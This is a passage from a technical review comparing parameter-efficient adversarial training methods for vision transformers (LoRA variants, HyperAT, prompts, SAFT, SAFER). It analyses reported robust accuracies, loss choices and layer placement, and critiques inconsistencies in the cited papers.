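| Yuan and colleagues | MART | 83.65 / 49.02 | 84.82 / 46.01 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| *Sparse Fine-Tuning* | TRADES | 86.24 / 41.38 | 86.26 / 38.00 | 3.38 | 2.53 |
| | MART | 75.91 / 44.73 | 66.66 / 38.00 | 6.73 | 2.53 |
| *Hyper Adversarial Tuning* | TRADES | 85.70 / 48.09 | 86.37 / 49.07 | −0.98 | 1.30 |
| | MART | 83.45 / 47.15 | 82.44 / 47.18 | −0.03 | 1.30 |
| | DKL | 85.11 / 49.21 | 83.45 / 50.40 | −1.19 | 1.30 |

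In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, changing the loss barely affected the gap between FullLoRA and full fine-tuning. FullLoRA reached 47.66% with MART, 1.36 points below full fine-tuning, compared with 1.29 points below under plain PGD training. They also tried PRM, a technique from Mo and colleagues that keeps the loss the same but removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches during training. With PRM, LoRA was 3.03 points below full fine-tuning and FullLoRA was 1.45 below. AGAT, which speeds up training by using attention to decide which tokens to drop, lowered robust accuracy by five to six points for all three methods, but the gaps remained similar, at 3.18 points for LoRA and 1.83 for FullLoRA.

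These nine matching results deserve less weight than usual as evidence that the modules cause the gap, because they are strangely regular. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, MART raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.69 to 0.89 points for full fine-tuning, LoRA and FullLoRA alike. A new loss would not normally help three methods on three datasets so equally. The Imagenette figures also don't fit a test set of 500 images. Full fine-tuning with MART scores 68.49% there, which would be 342.45 images, and no average over five runs gives that number either. The paper doesn't explain this.

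The choice of loss mattered much more in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. Switching from plain PGD training to TRADES raised LoRA's clean accuracy from 79.51% to 86.26%, level with full fine-tuning, but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.63 points, and LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning under attack. The paper's own method, which trains selected backbone weights, reached 41.04% with TRADES, slightly below full fine-tuning at 41.38%. The paper describes this method as ahead of full fine-tuning, but that holds only under PGD.

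MART greatly reduced every method's clean accuracy in this study, and only full fine-tuning became more robust to AutoAttack. Full fine-tuning lost 9.13 points of clean accuracy and gained 3.57 points under AutoAttack. LoRA lost 12.85 points of clean accuracy and 0.63 points under AutoAttack. The selected weights lost 11.87 points of clean accuracy, falling to 70.68%, and 1.11 points under AutoAttack, falling to 40.50%. Testing with PGD-20 alone would have hidden LoRA's loss of robustness, because MART raised LoRA's accuracy under that attack by 0.73 points.

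The paper's explanation is that MART weights each training image differently, which works best when all the model's parameters can change. The other two studies don't support this as a general rule, since MART did not noticeably widen LoRA's gap in either. The three versions of MART probably weren't equivalent. Compared with plain PGD training, MART changed the clean accuracy of full fine-tuning by +0.82 points in one study, −3.77 in another and −9.13 in the third. Different values of $\lambda$, the weight on the KL penalty, could produce this spread, but none of the papers gives the value used for MART.

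*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* reports in an appendix that LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning with TRADES and DKL and equally robust with MART. This contradicts the paper's main text, where LoRA was less robust, but that comparison used only plain PGD training, the one loss of the four with which LoRA did worse. The LoRA modules were about twice as large as in the other two studies, which may partly explain these results. The paper reports no repeated runs, but a lead of about one point exceeds the usual variation between runs if the standard deviation of 0.09 points that Yuan and colleagues found for FullLoRA is typical.

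It also makes sense to compare the methods with each using its best loss. In Yuan and colleagues' study, MART is best for all three methods, and the gaps stay at 3.01 and 1.36 points. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning*, full fine-tuning does best with MART and LoRA with plain PGD training, which widens LoRA's gap to 6.10 points. Tuning only the selected weights led full fine-tuning by 0.45 points under plain PGD training but trails it by 3.12 points when each uses its best loss, although full fine-tuning loses clean accuracy in gaining that robustness. In *Hyper Adversarial Tuning*, full fine-tuning and LoRA both do best with DKL, and LoRA leads by 1.19 points. The choice of loss can therefore change the size of the gap and even which method leads, but no loss has closed the gap in more than one study.

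### How HyperAT works

HyperAT is based on the idea that a network learns some of the same things from different defences. It treats each defence as a separate task and trains one hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another, to produce the LoRA matrices for all of them. The default version combines plain PGD training, MART, TRADES and DKL.

Three trained vectors, or embeddings, tell the hypernetwork which LoRA module to produce. The vector $m_\tau$ stands for the defence, $l_i$ for the transformer layer and $p_j$ for the position of the weight matrix within the layer. A small two-layer network $h$ combines them into one vector $\nu$, and the hypernetwork multiplies $\nu$ by two large trained matrices to get the entries of $A$ and $B$:

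$$\nu = h(m_\tau, l_i, p_j), \qquad A = W^A \nu, \qquad B = W^B \nu .$$

The modules go on the usual five matrices in each layer. There are only three position embeddings, so the query, key and value matrices probably share one.

For each batch, the program draws one of the four defences at random and generates its LoRA matrices. It then creates adversarial images with that defence's attack, computes that defence's loss, and updates the hypernetwork and $h$. On CIFAR-10, 40 epochs with batches of 256 images take about 7,840 updates, or roughly 1,960 per defence. Training four separate LoRAs for 40 epochs each would take four times as many updates.

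The defences influence one another because they share $W^A$ and $W^B$. Suppose a TRADES batch gives the gradient $g$ with respect to the entries of $A$. With learning rate $\eta$, a plain gradient step changes $W^A$ by $-\eta\, g\nu^\top$. For another defence, whose vector at the same place is $\nu'$, the entries of $A$ then change by

$$-\eta\,(\nu \cdot \nu')\, g .$$

The more similar the two vectors are, the more the second defence's module learns from a batch that belonged to the first. If the vectors are perpendicular, this step doesn't affect the second module.

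After training, HyperAT generates one set of LoRA matrices for each defence and averages the sets with equal weights. HyperAT+ instead learns a weight for each defence in each layer, or 48 weights for four defences and 12 layers. It keeps everything else fixed and minimizes the TRADES loss on a few training images attacked with PGD-10. The default is seven iterations because accuracy tends to decline with more, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the attacked images.

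The paper is inconsistent about which weights HyperAT trains. The text describes training only the hypernetwork and the embedding network, with most of the backbone frozen. The pseudocode also starts by freezing most of the backbone's weights $\theta$, but a later line updates $\theta$ along with everything else. The reported 18.26 million trained parameters support the text, since training the whole backbone too would bring the total above 100 million. The later line probably updates only a few unfrozen weights, such as those of the new classification head, but the paper doesn't list them. The abstract of the journal version of *Hyper Adversarial Tuning* (*Pattern Recognition*, March 2026) describes the same hypernetwork and doesn't list them either. If they include the patch embedding, some of HyperAT's robustness may come from training it.

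### Does HyperAT beat full fine-tuning?

These are the most relevant results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, all from *Hyper Adversarial Tuning*:

| Training | Trained parameters (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, DKL | 85.15 | 85.11 | 49.21 |
| LoRA, DKL | 9.36 | 83.45 | 50.40 |
| Four separately trained LoRAs, merged | – | 88.76 | 46.70 |
| HyperAT | 18.26 | 85.54 | 50.29 |
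| HyperAT+ | 18.26 | 85.96 | 50.47 |

HyperAT beats the most robust of the four full fine-tuning runs by 1.08 points, and HyperAT+ beats it by 1.26. The paper presents this as surpassing full fine-tuning with far fewer trained parameters. However, HyperAT uses four losses while each full fine-tuning run uses one, so the methods differ in both their losses and their number of trained parameters.

A plain LoRA trained with DKL alone reached 50.40% robust accuracy, slightly above HyperAT and 0.07 percentage points below HyperAT+. It used about half as many trained parameters and no hypernetwork. LoRA with the right loss can therefore achieve nearly all of HyperAT's gain in robust accuracy over full fine-tuning.

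The merged independent LoRAs are a fairer comparison in one respect, because they use the same four losses as HyperAT. HyperAT beats them by 3.59 points. But the merged model was less robust than any of its four parts, which separately scored between 47.18% and 50.40% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy, 88.76%, was higher than that of any part. This is what one would expect if the four updates partly cancelled each other out and left the network closer to its pretrained state.

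The way of merging may have contributed. The paper describes merging the weights of the LoRA modules, which could mean averaging the products $B_\tau A_\tau$ or averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately. Separate averaging gives

$$\Big(\tfrac14 \sum_\sigma B_\sigma\Big)\Big(\tfrac14 \sum_\tau A_\tau\Big) = \tfrac{1}{16} \sum_{\sigma,\tau} B_\sigma A_\tau ,$$

and 12 of these 16 terms combine the $B$ of one defence with the $A$ of another. In independently trained LoRAs, the first row of one $A$ need not measure the same feature as the first row of another, so the mixed terms may be little more than noise. HyperAT's matrices all come from one hypernetwork and are more likely to line up. Averaging the products would avoid the mixed terms and make a better test, as would rescaling the merged update to its original size.

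HyperAT's four LoRAs also work without merging, and their results suggest that the shared training matters more than the averaging. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.15% for plain PGD training, 49.49% for MART, 49.85% for TRADES and 50.21% for DKL. The first three are 0.78 to 2.31 points better than the corresponding LoRAs trained alone, while the DKL module is 0.19 points worse. The weaker defences apparently benefited from sharing a hypernetwork with DKL. Averaging all four LoRAs improved on the DKL module by only 0.08 points.

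The experiment on the number of defences is also less convincing because the number and the choice of defences changed together. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.21% with two defences (plain PGD training and MART) to 49.67% with TRADES added, 50.29% with DKL added and 50.59% with SCORE, which replaces the KL divergence with a distance measure. DKL was the strongest of the first four defences but was added fourth. Combining only plain PGD training and DKL gave 50.38%, slightly more than all four together. Among the combinations of two to four defences, every one that included DKL scored between 50.04% and 50.38%, while every one without it stayed below 49.7%.

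HyperAT's advantage is clearer in clean accuracy. It classified 85.54% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.45% for LoRA with DKL, at almost the same robustness. At rank 32 instead of the default 16, it reached 87.83% clean accuracy and 50.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best combination of the two among the paper's results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10. However, clean accuracy varied irregularly with rank, from 86.86% at rank 8 to 85.54% at 16, 87.83% at 32 and 87.38% at 64. Some of this is probably variation between runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

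AutoLoRA trains a LoRA branch on the clean objective and the backbone on the adversarial one. In *Hyper Adversarial Tuning*'s comparison, it trained 87.51 million parameters and reached 80.70% clean accuracy and 46.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, both lower than full fine-tuning with plain PGD training. For few-shot learning on unfamiliar kinds of images, *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs* (Yang, Liu and Wei, 2024) trains a pool of LoRAs at several levels of robustness and merges them at test time, instead of fixing one average in advance.

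HyperAT's lead over full fine-tuning doesn't hold on every backbone. On the larger ViT-L (302 million weights), full fine-tuning with DKL reached 51.13%, compared with 50.87% for HyperAT and 51.04% for HyperAT+. HyperAT's clean accuracy was almost five points higher than full fine-tuning's, though. On DeiT-B, which is about the same size as ViT-B, HyperAT led by 0.40 points. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B, it led by 1.00 point under AutoAttack and by 3.83 points on clean images.

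The lead looks largest on Imagenette, at 2.60 points for HyperAT and 3.39 for HyperAT+, but these figures may come from very few images. Of the 24 accuracies reported there for adversarially trained models, 14 equal a whole number of images divided by 256, to two decimal places of a percentage. Only about one would do so by chance. This suggests that the tests used a few batches of 64 images rather than all 3,925 test images. With 256 images, each accuracy under attack has a standard error of about three points.

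The paper compares HyperAT only with full fine-tuning on one loss at a time, so it does not show whether small modules benefit more than a full network from several losses. Testing this would require fine-tuning all the weights while drawing the same four losses at random.

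## Placement experiments: which parts of the network need trainable modules

The placement of trained parameters can matter a great deal, even when their number stays the same. Eskandar and colleagues gained 6.5 points of robust accuracy by spreading prompts from the first layer across the first four. LoRA modules normally cover all the transformer layers, and Yuan and colleagues gained only about one point by extending them to the patch embedding and the head.

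### Spreading 96 prompts over more layers

Eskandar and colleagues divided a fixed pool of 96 prompts among the first layers of a ViT-B. At one extreme, all 96 went into layer 1. At the other, each of the 12 layers received eight. Every run trained only the prompts and a new head, about 81,000 parameters in total, and every attack ran through the prompts. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Layers with prompts | Prompts per layer | Clean | PGD-10 |
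|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 27.33 | 18.34 |
| 1–2 | 48 | 32.74 | 21.07 |
| 1–4 | 24 | 40.03 | 24.83 |
| 1–6 | 16 | 40.78 | 25.49 |
| 1–8 | 12 | 41.14 | 25.68 |
| 1–12 | 8 | 40.24 | 25.17 |

The gain levels off after four layers. From there on, robust accuracy varies by only 0.85 points, which is too little to interpret because separate runs probably differ by about a point. The same paper reports one configuration (ADAPT-KL with every-layer prompts and a trained patch embedding) at 40.21% in one table and 39.23% in another.

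Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. Of the correctly classified images, 67% stayed correct under attack with prompts in layer 1 alone, compared with 62% with prompts in four layers. Spreading the prompts therefore improved classification in general but did not make correct answers harder to overturn. A clean accuracy of 27% is very low for a pretrained ViT-B with ten classes. Input-layer prompts reached 93.21% in the same study when the training attack ignored them, so they can classify clean images well. But they apparently can't reach a low adversarial loss, and training then sacrifices clean accuracy for little robustness.

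The design always puts modules in the earliest layers, so it can't separate the effect of which layers have modules from the effect of how many do. Modules in any four layers might be enough, or they might need to be in layers 1 to 4.

The number of prompts per layer also changes, and the one-layer run may have suffered because its 96 prompts took attention away from the image. If every key matched a query equally well, 96 prompts next to 197 ordinary tokens would take 33% of the first layer's attention, compared with 11% for 24 prompts and 4% for eight. In a separate experiment, a much smaller set of input-layer prompts reached 44.72% clean accuracy, 17 points more than the 96 prompts, although its robust accuracy was three points lower. Extra prompts shouldn't make clean images so much harder to classify, so the 96 may have trained badly.

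Eskandar and colleagues treat the one-layer run as equivalent to input-layer prompts, but whether it is depends on the implementation. Input-layer prompts stay in the sequence, so later layers can attend to them, whereas prompts that enter only as keys and values in layer 1 are not available to later layers. If the run used the second kind, its result underestimates how well ordinary input-layer prompts work.

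### Training the patch embedding as well

Another ablation on CIFAR-10 compares the two prompt designs with and without a trained patch embedding. Clean accuracy comes first and PGD-10 accuracy second:

| What training changes | Trained parameters | ADAPT-CE | ADAPT-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-layer prompts | 19K | 44.72 / 15.24 | 39.77 / 9.54 |
| Every-layer prompts | 230K | 67.45 / 26.75 | 58.40 / 29.25 |
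| Input-layer prompts and patch embedding | 600K | 67.80 / 29.44 | 56.48 / 30.31 |
| Every-layer prompts and patch embedding | 820K | 79.05 / 38.27 | 67.24 / 39.23 |

With ADAPT-CE, training the patch embedding added 14.20 points to the robust accuracy of input-layer prompts, and prompting every layer added 11.51. Doing both added 23.03, only 2.68 less than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two changes mostly correct different weaknesses. With ADAPT-KL, the separate gains were 20.77 and 19.71 points, but the combined gain was 29.69, which is 10.79 less than their sum, so the two changes overlap a good deal.

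The parameter counts of 19K and 230K match 25 prompts at the input and 25 prompts in each of the 12 layers, excluding the head. Prompting every layer instead of only the input therefore adds 211,200 parameters. Training the patch embedding adds far more, 590,592, but had less effect per parameter than the extra prompts.

Prompts probably couldn't replace the patch embedding, though, even with as many parameters. Its 590,592 parameters are enough for another 64 prompts in every layer. Those extra prompts would have to add 11.52 points to match the patch embedding's gain over every-layer prompts alone under ADAPT-CE. Going from eight to 25 prompts per layer, across the two experiments, raised robust accuracy by only 1.58 points with ADAPT-CE and 4.08 with ADAPT-KL.

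A small calculation shows why this layer could matter so much. Each output of the patch embedding is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ of the pixel values in a patch, and an attacker who can move each value by $\epsilon$ can move the sum by at most

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

If one output of the patch embedding weights 48 pixel values by 1/48 each, it measures their average brightness. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, an attacker can shift this output by 0.031, which hardly matters if the average is 0.5. If the weights instead alternate between 1/48 and −1/48, the output measures fine texture. The attacker can still shift it by 0.031, but a faint texture may produce an output of only 0.02, so the attack can reverse its sign. Retraining the patch embedding can reduce the strength of such fragile features before they reach the frozen layers.

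### Extending LoRA to the head and patch embedding

Yuan and colleagues added modules to one component at a time, at rank 32, on a ViT-B and CIFAR-10:

| Where the modules sit | Trained parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward network | 4.72 | 84.11 | 49.96 | 45.13 |
| The same, plus head | 4.74 | 84.36 | 50.31 | 45.59 |
| The same, plus patch embedding | 4.74 | 84.21 | 50.49 | 45.67 |
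| All four | 4.77 | 85.55 | 50.83 | 46.26 |
| All four, with added normalization | 4.85 | 87.12 | 51.38 | 46.94 |

Adding trainable modules to the head raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.46 points, adding them to the patch embedding raises it by 0.54, and adding them to both raises it by 1.13. The normalization adds another 0.68. These gains are larger than the usual variation between repeated runs of FullLoRA, but the 0.08-point difference between the head and the patch embedding is not.

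The parameter budgets here are close enough for a fair comparison. The modules on the head and patch embedding have about 51,000 parameters, 1% of the total. Adding them improves results as much as doubling FullLoRA's rank from 16 to 32, which adds 2.39 million parameters. Once the middle of the network has plenty of trainable parameters, those added at the two ends give a large gain per parameter.

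The table doesn't show the effect of the normalization alone, because Yuan and colleagues added it last. In the *Sparse Fine-Tuning* rerun, the normalization improved plain LoRA by only 0.44 points.

Tuning the patch embedding added 14 points in ADAPT and half a point here. The size of the trained layer may explain part of the difference, since ADAPT's patches have 16 times as many pixels and ADAPT trains the whole layer instead of a small module. A filter over a larger patch can also separate coarse patterns from fine ones more precisely. But the starting points differ even more. ADAPT's input-layer prompts had only 15.24% robust accuracy under PGD-10, which left much room to improve. Yuan and colleagues started with 4.72 million trained parameters in the transformer layers, which can presumably provide much of the same benefit as tuning the patch embedding.

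### Training a single component

Yuan and colleagues also adversarially trained the patch embedding alone and the layer-normalization scales and biases alone. They took these baselines from *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (2022), in which Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal gave a ViT-B separate copies of such components for clean and attacked images but also trained the shared backbone.

On CIFAR-10, the patch embedding and the normalization parameters are almost the same size, about 38,000 parameters each. Training only the patch embedding gave 41.14% clean accuracy and 15.13% under AutoAttack, while training only the normalization parameters gave 35.64% and 20.97%. On Imagenette, robust accuracy was 24.80% for the patch embedding and 27.60% for the normalization parameters, a difference of 14 test images.

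The normalization parameters lie in every layer, which may be why they did better under attack. But they can only rescale and shift each of the 768 features, not combine them in new ways. Aurora, which changes the attention matrices of all layers, was nearly twice as robust on CIFAR-10 with roughly twice the budget. At small budgets, the choice of component matters far more than it does in the LoRA ablation.

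The learning rate may have widened these differences. Yuan and colleagues used a rate of 1 for the two single-component runs and 0.1 for Aurora, and report no search over rates. Both single-component runs resemble ADAPT's first-layer prompts. The network began with 98.65% clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowered this by more than 57 points without making the network very robust.

### Choosing layers by the sharpness of the loss

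Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, choose the layers to train by a measurement instead of by type. Their method begins with ordinary adversarial training of all weights. It then ranks the layers by sharpness, which is how much the adversarial loss can rise when one layer's weights $w_i$ move by a distance of at most $\rho$. To first order, the worst move is along the gradient, so for a batch of images the sharpness is

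$$\gamma_i \approx \rho \sum_x \left\| \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i, x)}{\partial w_i} \right\|_2 ,$$

and one backward pass gives it for every layer. SAFER trains the sharpest 5% or so and freezes the rest, then ranks the layers again every ten epochs. For the selected layers it uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that computes each update at a slightly shifted, worse set of weights, so that training favours flat regions of the loss. The reasoning is that sharp layers are the ones most prone to overfitting.

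Two control experiments make SAFER relevant to placement. One trains randomly chosen layers, which also change during training. The other, in the supplement to *SAFER* (2025), keeps the layers that were sharpest at the start. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.03:

| Network | All weights | Random layers | Sharpest layers, fixed | Sharpest layers, chosen again every ten epochs |
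|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (a small ViT) | 45.12 | 45.38 | 47.53 | 50.12 |
| ViT-S | 48.11 | 46.19 | 46.21 | 50.12 |
| Swin-B | 46.89 | 44.38 | 50.19 | 52.00 |

The column for all weights uses SAM for the first two networks and ordinary gradient descent for Swin-B. Training random layers was about as good as training everything on DeiT-Ti and around two points worse on the other two networks, so freezing most of the network brings no benefit by itself, and the benefit comes from the choice of layers. But on ViT-S, the sharpest layers did no better than random ones when the selection stayed the same throughout training. Updating the selection during training mattered as much there as the selection rule, and modules that stay in one place would not get that benefit.

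The sharpest layers were between the two ends of the network. DeiT-Ti and ViT-S each have 36 candidates, probably three for each of the 12 transformer layers. If so, the five sharpest candidates in DeiT-Ti are all in layers 3 to 6, while those in ViT-S are spread from layer 2 to layer 9. Training two of the 36 gave the best results, and adding more lowered accuracy. The ranking hardly changed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

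A different criterion would have picked worse layers. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* also trains only the layers it ranks as critical, using a feature-based measure, and reports gains of over 2%. But when Gopal and colleagues applied CLAT to DeiT-Ti, the model's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 48.10% to 46.29%.

The PGD figures for SAFER itself should be read with caution. On DeiT-Ti, its accuracy is 18 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, while the gap for ordinary adversarial training in the same study is less than five points. Gopal and colleagues rule out masked gradients because, they report, transferred attacks did less damage than white-box attacks. Their ViT-S results contradict this, since the SAFER-trained network kept 68.89% accuracy under white-box PGD-20 but only 64.23% when the perturbations came from a DeiT-S. A transferred attack that does more damage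 than a white-box one is a recognized symptom of a misleading gradient, so the AutoAttack column is the one to use.

Gopal and colleagues tested the extension to LoRA and DoRA only with PGD-20. On a ViT-B and CIFAR-10, LoRA scored 60.70% with ordinary adversarial training, 65.10% with SAM and 70.20% with SAFER, and DoRA scored 61.50%, 66.10% and 71.30%. Layer selection might explain only the gain from SAM to SAFER, about five points for both. But LoRA with ordinary adversarial training already beat their full adversarial fine-tuning, at 52.98%, by almost eight points, whereas Yuan and colleagues found LoRA about three points behind full fine-tuning under the same kind of attack. Without AutoAttack figures, these results are weak evidence of where LoRA modules belong.

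SAFER also tests something different from the module studies, because it adversarially trains every layer before freezing any. When Gopal and colleagues trained only the selected layers from the start, the network converged much more slowly but eventually became competitive with ordinary adversarial training. A normally pretrained, frozen backbone may need changes in layers that SAFER can freeze.

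### Freezing variants in *Elytra*

In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) train LoRA modules as security patches for traffic-sign classifiers, with a separate patch for each type of attack. They compare a patch with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning that freezes different numbers of layers. Freezing fewer layers improved accuracy on attacked images, and a network with one frozen layer did about as well as a rank-16 patch. With three layers frozen, the network had 63.6 million more trained parameters than the patch but matched it only on clean images.

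The attacks don't measure robustness in the usual sense, so these results support LoRA less strongly than they appear to. Neddo and colleagues train the patch on fixed perturbations that maximize the loss of the unpatched network. ADAPT's baselines appear to have failed in the same way. The test attacks also look weak. An undefended ViT-B kept 73.65% accuracy under AutoAttack with a starting radius of 8/255, where accuracy should be close to zero. The patch trained on AutoAttack images scored 97.92%, only one point below its clean accuracy.

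The placement of the LoRA modules is also unclear. The main text puts them on the attention blocks, feed-forward networks and head. The appendix limits them to the query and value matrices and the head, but its table of settings lists the query, key, value and output matrices. The freezing comparison therefore can't show which layers need to change for robustness.

Neddo and colleagues also tried combining patches. Averaging five separately trained patches reduced clean accuracy on the ViT-B to 59.30%, a problem similar to the one with merging in HyperAT. Training each new patch on top of the previous ones kept clean accuracy at 99.42%.

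### Evidence about early layers

None of these experiments puts the same modules into early, middle and late layers in turn. Some recent work studies the role of depth in other ways, and much of it suggests that the early layers matter most.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares the ordinary version of CLIP, an image-text model, with two adversarially fine-tuned versions. Their internal features already differ clearly in the shallow layers. When the study replaced the ordinary model's layers step by step with those of a robust one, robustness levelled off early, and the embedding layer and the first attention block mattered most. This resembles the plateau in ADAPT's prompt series. However, the result shows where robustness is located after full fine-tuning, which trained all the robust layers together. Small modules trained only there might not reach the same level.

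*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) neutralizes the effects of an attack in selected layers. Neutralizing them in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, and extending this to further layers changed little. When neutralization started at the last layer and extended backward, accuracy stayed near zero until the early layers were included. This is partly expected in any network that processes an image in sequence, because a clean output from the first layer gives every later layer clean input. The experiment doesn't test the difficult part, which is whether a small module in the first layer can learn to produce a clean output from an attacked image.

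By contrast, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025) found that changing intermediate layers, such as attention, balanced accuracy and robustness better than full fine-tuning or changing only peripheral layers. The study appears to use ordinary fine-tuning, which mainly tests how well a method preserves existing robustness, whereas adversarial training of a normal backbone has to create it.

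### Must the feature extractor change from within?

Eskandar and colleagues argue that every-layer prompts work better because the frozen feature extractor is vulnerable. In their view, input-layer prompts only change the extractor's input, whereas every-layer prompts change the function it computes. The prompt series supports this to some extent, because robust accuracy rises while the number of parameters stays fixed. The results of Hua and colleagues also lend some support. They trained only the head, which lies outside the feature extractor, and got far more robustness on an adversarially pretrained backbone than on a normal one.

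But the explanation is too strong. Training the patch embedding also changes only the input to the transformer layers, yet combining it with input-layer prompts gave higher robust accuracy than using every-layer prompts with a frozen patch embedding. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) may be another counterexample. It appends a few trained tokens to the input sequence of a frozen pretrained model and reports better robustness in classification and segmentation.

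The distinction between changing the function and changing its input is also not very sharp. Neither kind of prompt alters the backbone's weights, and both change how the network responds to an image. The difference is that every-layer prompts let training directly adjust the input to each layer's attention, which could make adversarial training easier for reasons largely unrelated to whether the extractor is vulnerable.

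A rough model shows what to expect from different positions. Let $\delta$ be a small perturbation of the pixels, $E$ the patch embedding, and $J_\ell$ the derivative of the correction that layer $\ell$ adds to its tokens. The difference between the attacked and the clean tokens after layer 12 is then approximately

$$d_{12} \approx (I + J_{12}) \cdots (I + J_2)(I + J_1)\, E\delta .$$

Suppose each layer multiplies the difference between clean and perturbed activations by 1.3. Twelve layers then multiply it by about 23. If modules in four of the layers could hold the factor at 1, the total would fall to about 8, whichever four layers they were in. The patch embedding is one more factor in the product, and early layers have no special advantage. If they turn out to have one, the cause must be something this simple calculation leaves out. For example, a perturbation may be easy to recognize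 in early layers but look like real evidence for another class in late ones.

Moving a fixed set of modules through the network would test whether the number of layers or their depth matters. With 24 prompts in each of four layers, researchers could compare layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, as well as four evenly spaced layers, all with 73,728 prompt parameters. The same comparison would work for LoRA at rank 24, which in four layers has 1,179,648 parameters, as many as rank 8 in all twelve. Researchers would need to choose a learning rate for each position and test each one with AutoAttack. Similar results for all four positions would suggest that the number of layers matters, while clearly better results for layers 1–4 would suggest that depth does.

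Testing whether the vulnerable extractor holds input-layer prompts back requires changing the backbone. Researchers could train input-layer and every-layer prompts of equal size on both a normal ViT-B and an adversarially pretrained one. If the extractor is the cause, the input-layer prompts' deficit of about seven points should nearly disappear on the robust backbone. If the deficit remains, and also appears when both kinds of prompts train only on clean images, the more likely explanation is that input-layer prompts are harder to train or less expressive on any backbone.

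## Analyses of the weights: is a low-rank update enough

With plain PGD training of a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, LoRA was one to three points less robust than full adversarial fine-tuning, even with modules in all 12 layers. Two studies analysed the weights to explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues point to layer normalization, whose scales and biases plain LoRA leaves frozen. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* attributes the gap to the low rank itself and instead trains a scattered few per cent of the original weights.

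### The normalization explanation

Yuan and colleagues compared a normally trained ViT-B with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. They averaged the absolute values of each type of parameter in each of the 12 layers and repeated the experiment five times. The two networks differed most in the scales and biases of the normalization layers before attention and before the feed-forward network.

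Some of this contrast may arise because the parameters differ in size. For example, if a typical normalization scale of 1 and a typical matrix entry of 0.03 both grow by 10%, they change by 0.1 and 0.003, so the first change looks 33 times as large on a plot of absolute values. Relative changes would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't give them. Averaging also hides changes inside a matrix when some entries grow and others shrink.

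There is still a good mathematical reason to expect LoRA to struggle with a change in normalization. Let $\hat{x}$ be a token after the layer has subtracted its mean and divided by its standard deviation, and let $W$ be the next weight matrix. Changing the scale from $a$ to $a'$ has the same effect as leaving the scale alone and changing $W$ by

$$\Delta W = W\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{a'}{a} - 1\right).$$

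If all 768 scales change, this matrix can have a rank of 768. A rank-32 module could reproduce the matrix exactly if only 32 scales changed, but could usually only approximate it if more did.

LNLoRA, the module with its own normalization that Yuan and colleagues built in response, has the same limitation. Its trained scale acts only on the path through $A$ and $B$ and can be absorbed into $A$ without changing the matrix's size, so the correction still has at most 32 directions for each token. The normalization adds only a division by each token's standard deviation, the removal of its mean and a constant bias. Even this should change little for the query, key and value matrices and the first feed-forward matrix, because their input comes directly from the backbone's own normalization layer.

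As a second piece of evidence, Yuan and colleagues merged each module into the backbone's weights and measured how far the result was from the fully fine-tuned network. FullLoRA ended closer than LoRA. But for this comparison they merged the normalization parameters of LNLoRA into the backbone's normalization layers, which stay frozen in the network they attacked. The merged network therefore computes a different function from the attacked network, and the paper reports no accuracy for the merged one. Plain LoRA also couldn't get closer in the normalization parameters, since it doesn't train any.

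Even a correct measurement of distance wouldn't show that normalization causes LoRA's gap, because two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function. For example, doubling the normalization scales has the same effect as doubling the next matrix.

Accuracy is a better test, but the results conflict. In the ablation by Yuan and colleagues, adding the normalization raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.68 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning* compares the two modules under AutoAttack in seven settings across three backbones, three datasets and three losses. LNLoRA's advantage ranges from −0.69 to +0.84 points and averages 0.06. LNLoRA was less robust with TRADES and MART.

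*Sparse Fine-Tuning* provides further evidence against the normalization explanation. Its method trains no normalization parameters, yet it was about as robust as full fine-tuning on ViT-B. Changing the backbone's normalization therefore doesn't seem necessary, although changes to the next matrix may have partly compensated for leaving it fixed. A more direct experiment, which neither study includes, would train plain LoRA together with the backbone's own scales and biases.

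### How SAFT selects weights

The method is called sparse adversarial fine-tuning, or SAFT. It begins with one calibration epoch of adversarial training, during which it adds up the size of each weight's gradient on attacked images. The score of weight $\theta_i$ is

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta, x+\delta, y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\,\right],$$

where PGD finds the perturbation $\delta$ against the current network. SAFT then selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores and trains only those, with

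$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L).$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for selected weights and 0 for all others, and it stays fixed during training. The search covers the four attention matrices and the two feed-forward matrices in each layer. These have about 84.9 million weights in a ViT-B, so 5% would be 4.2 million, but the paper reports 3.1 million trained weights and doesn't explain the difference.

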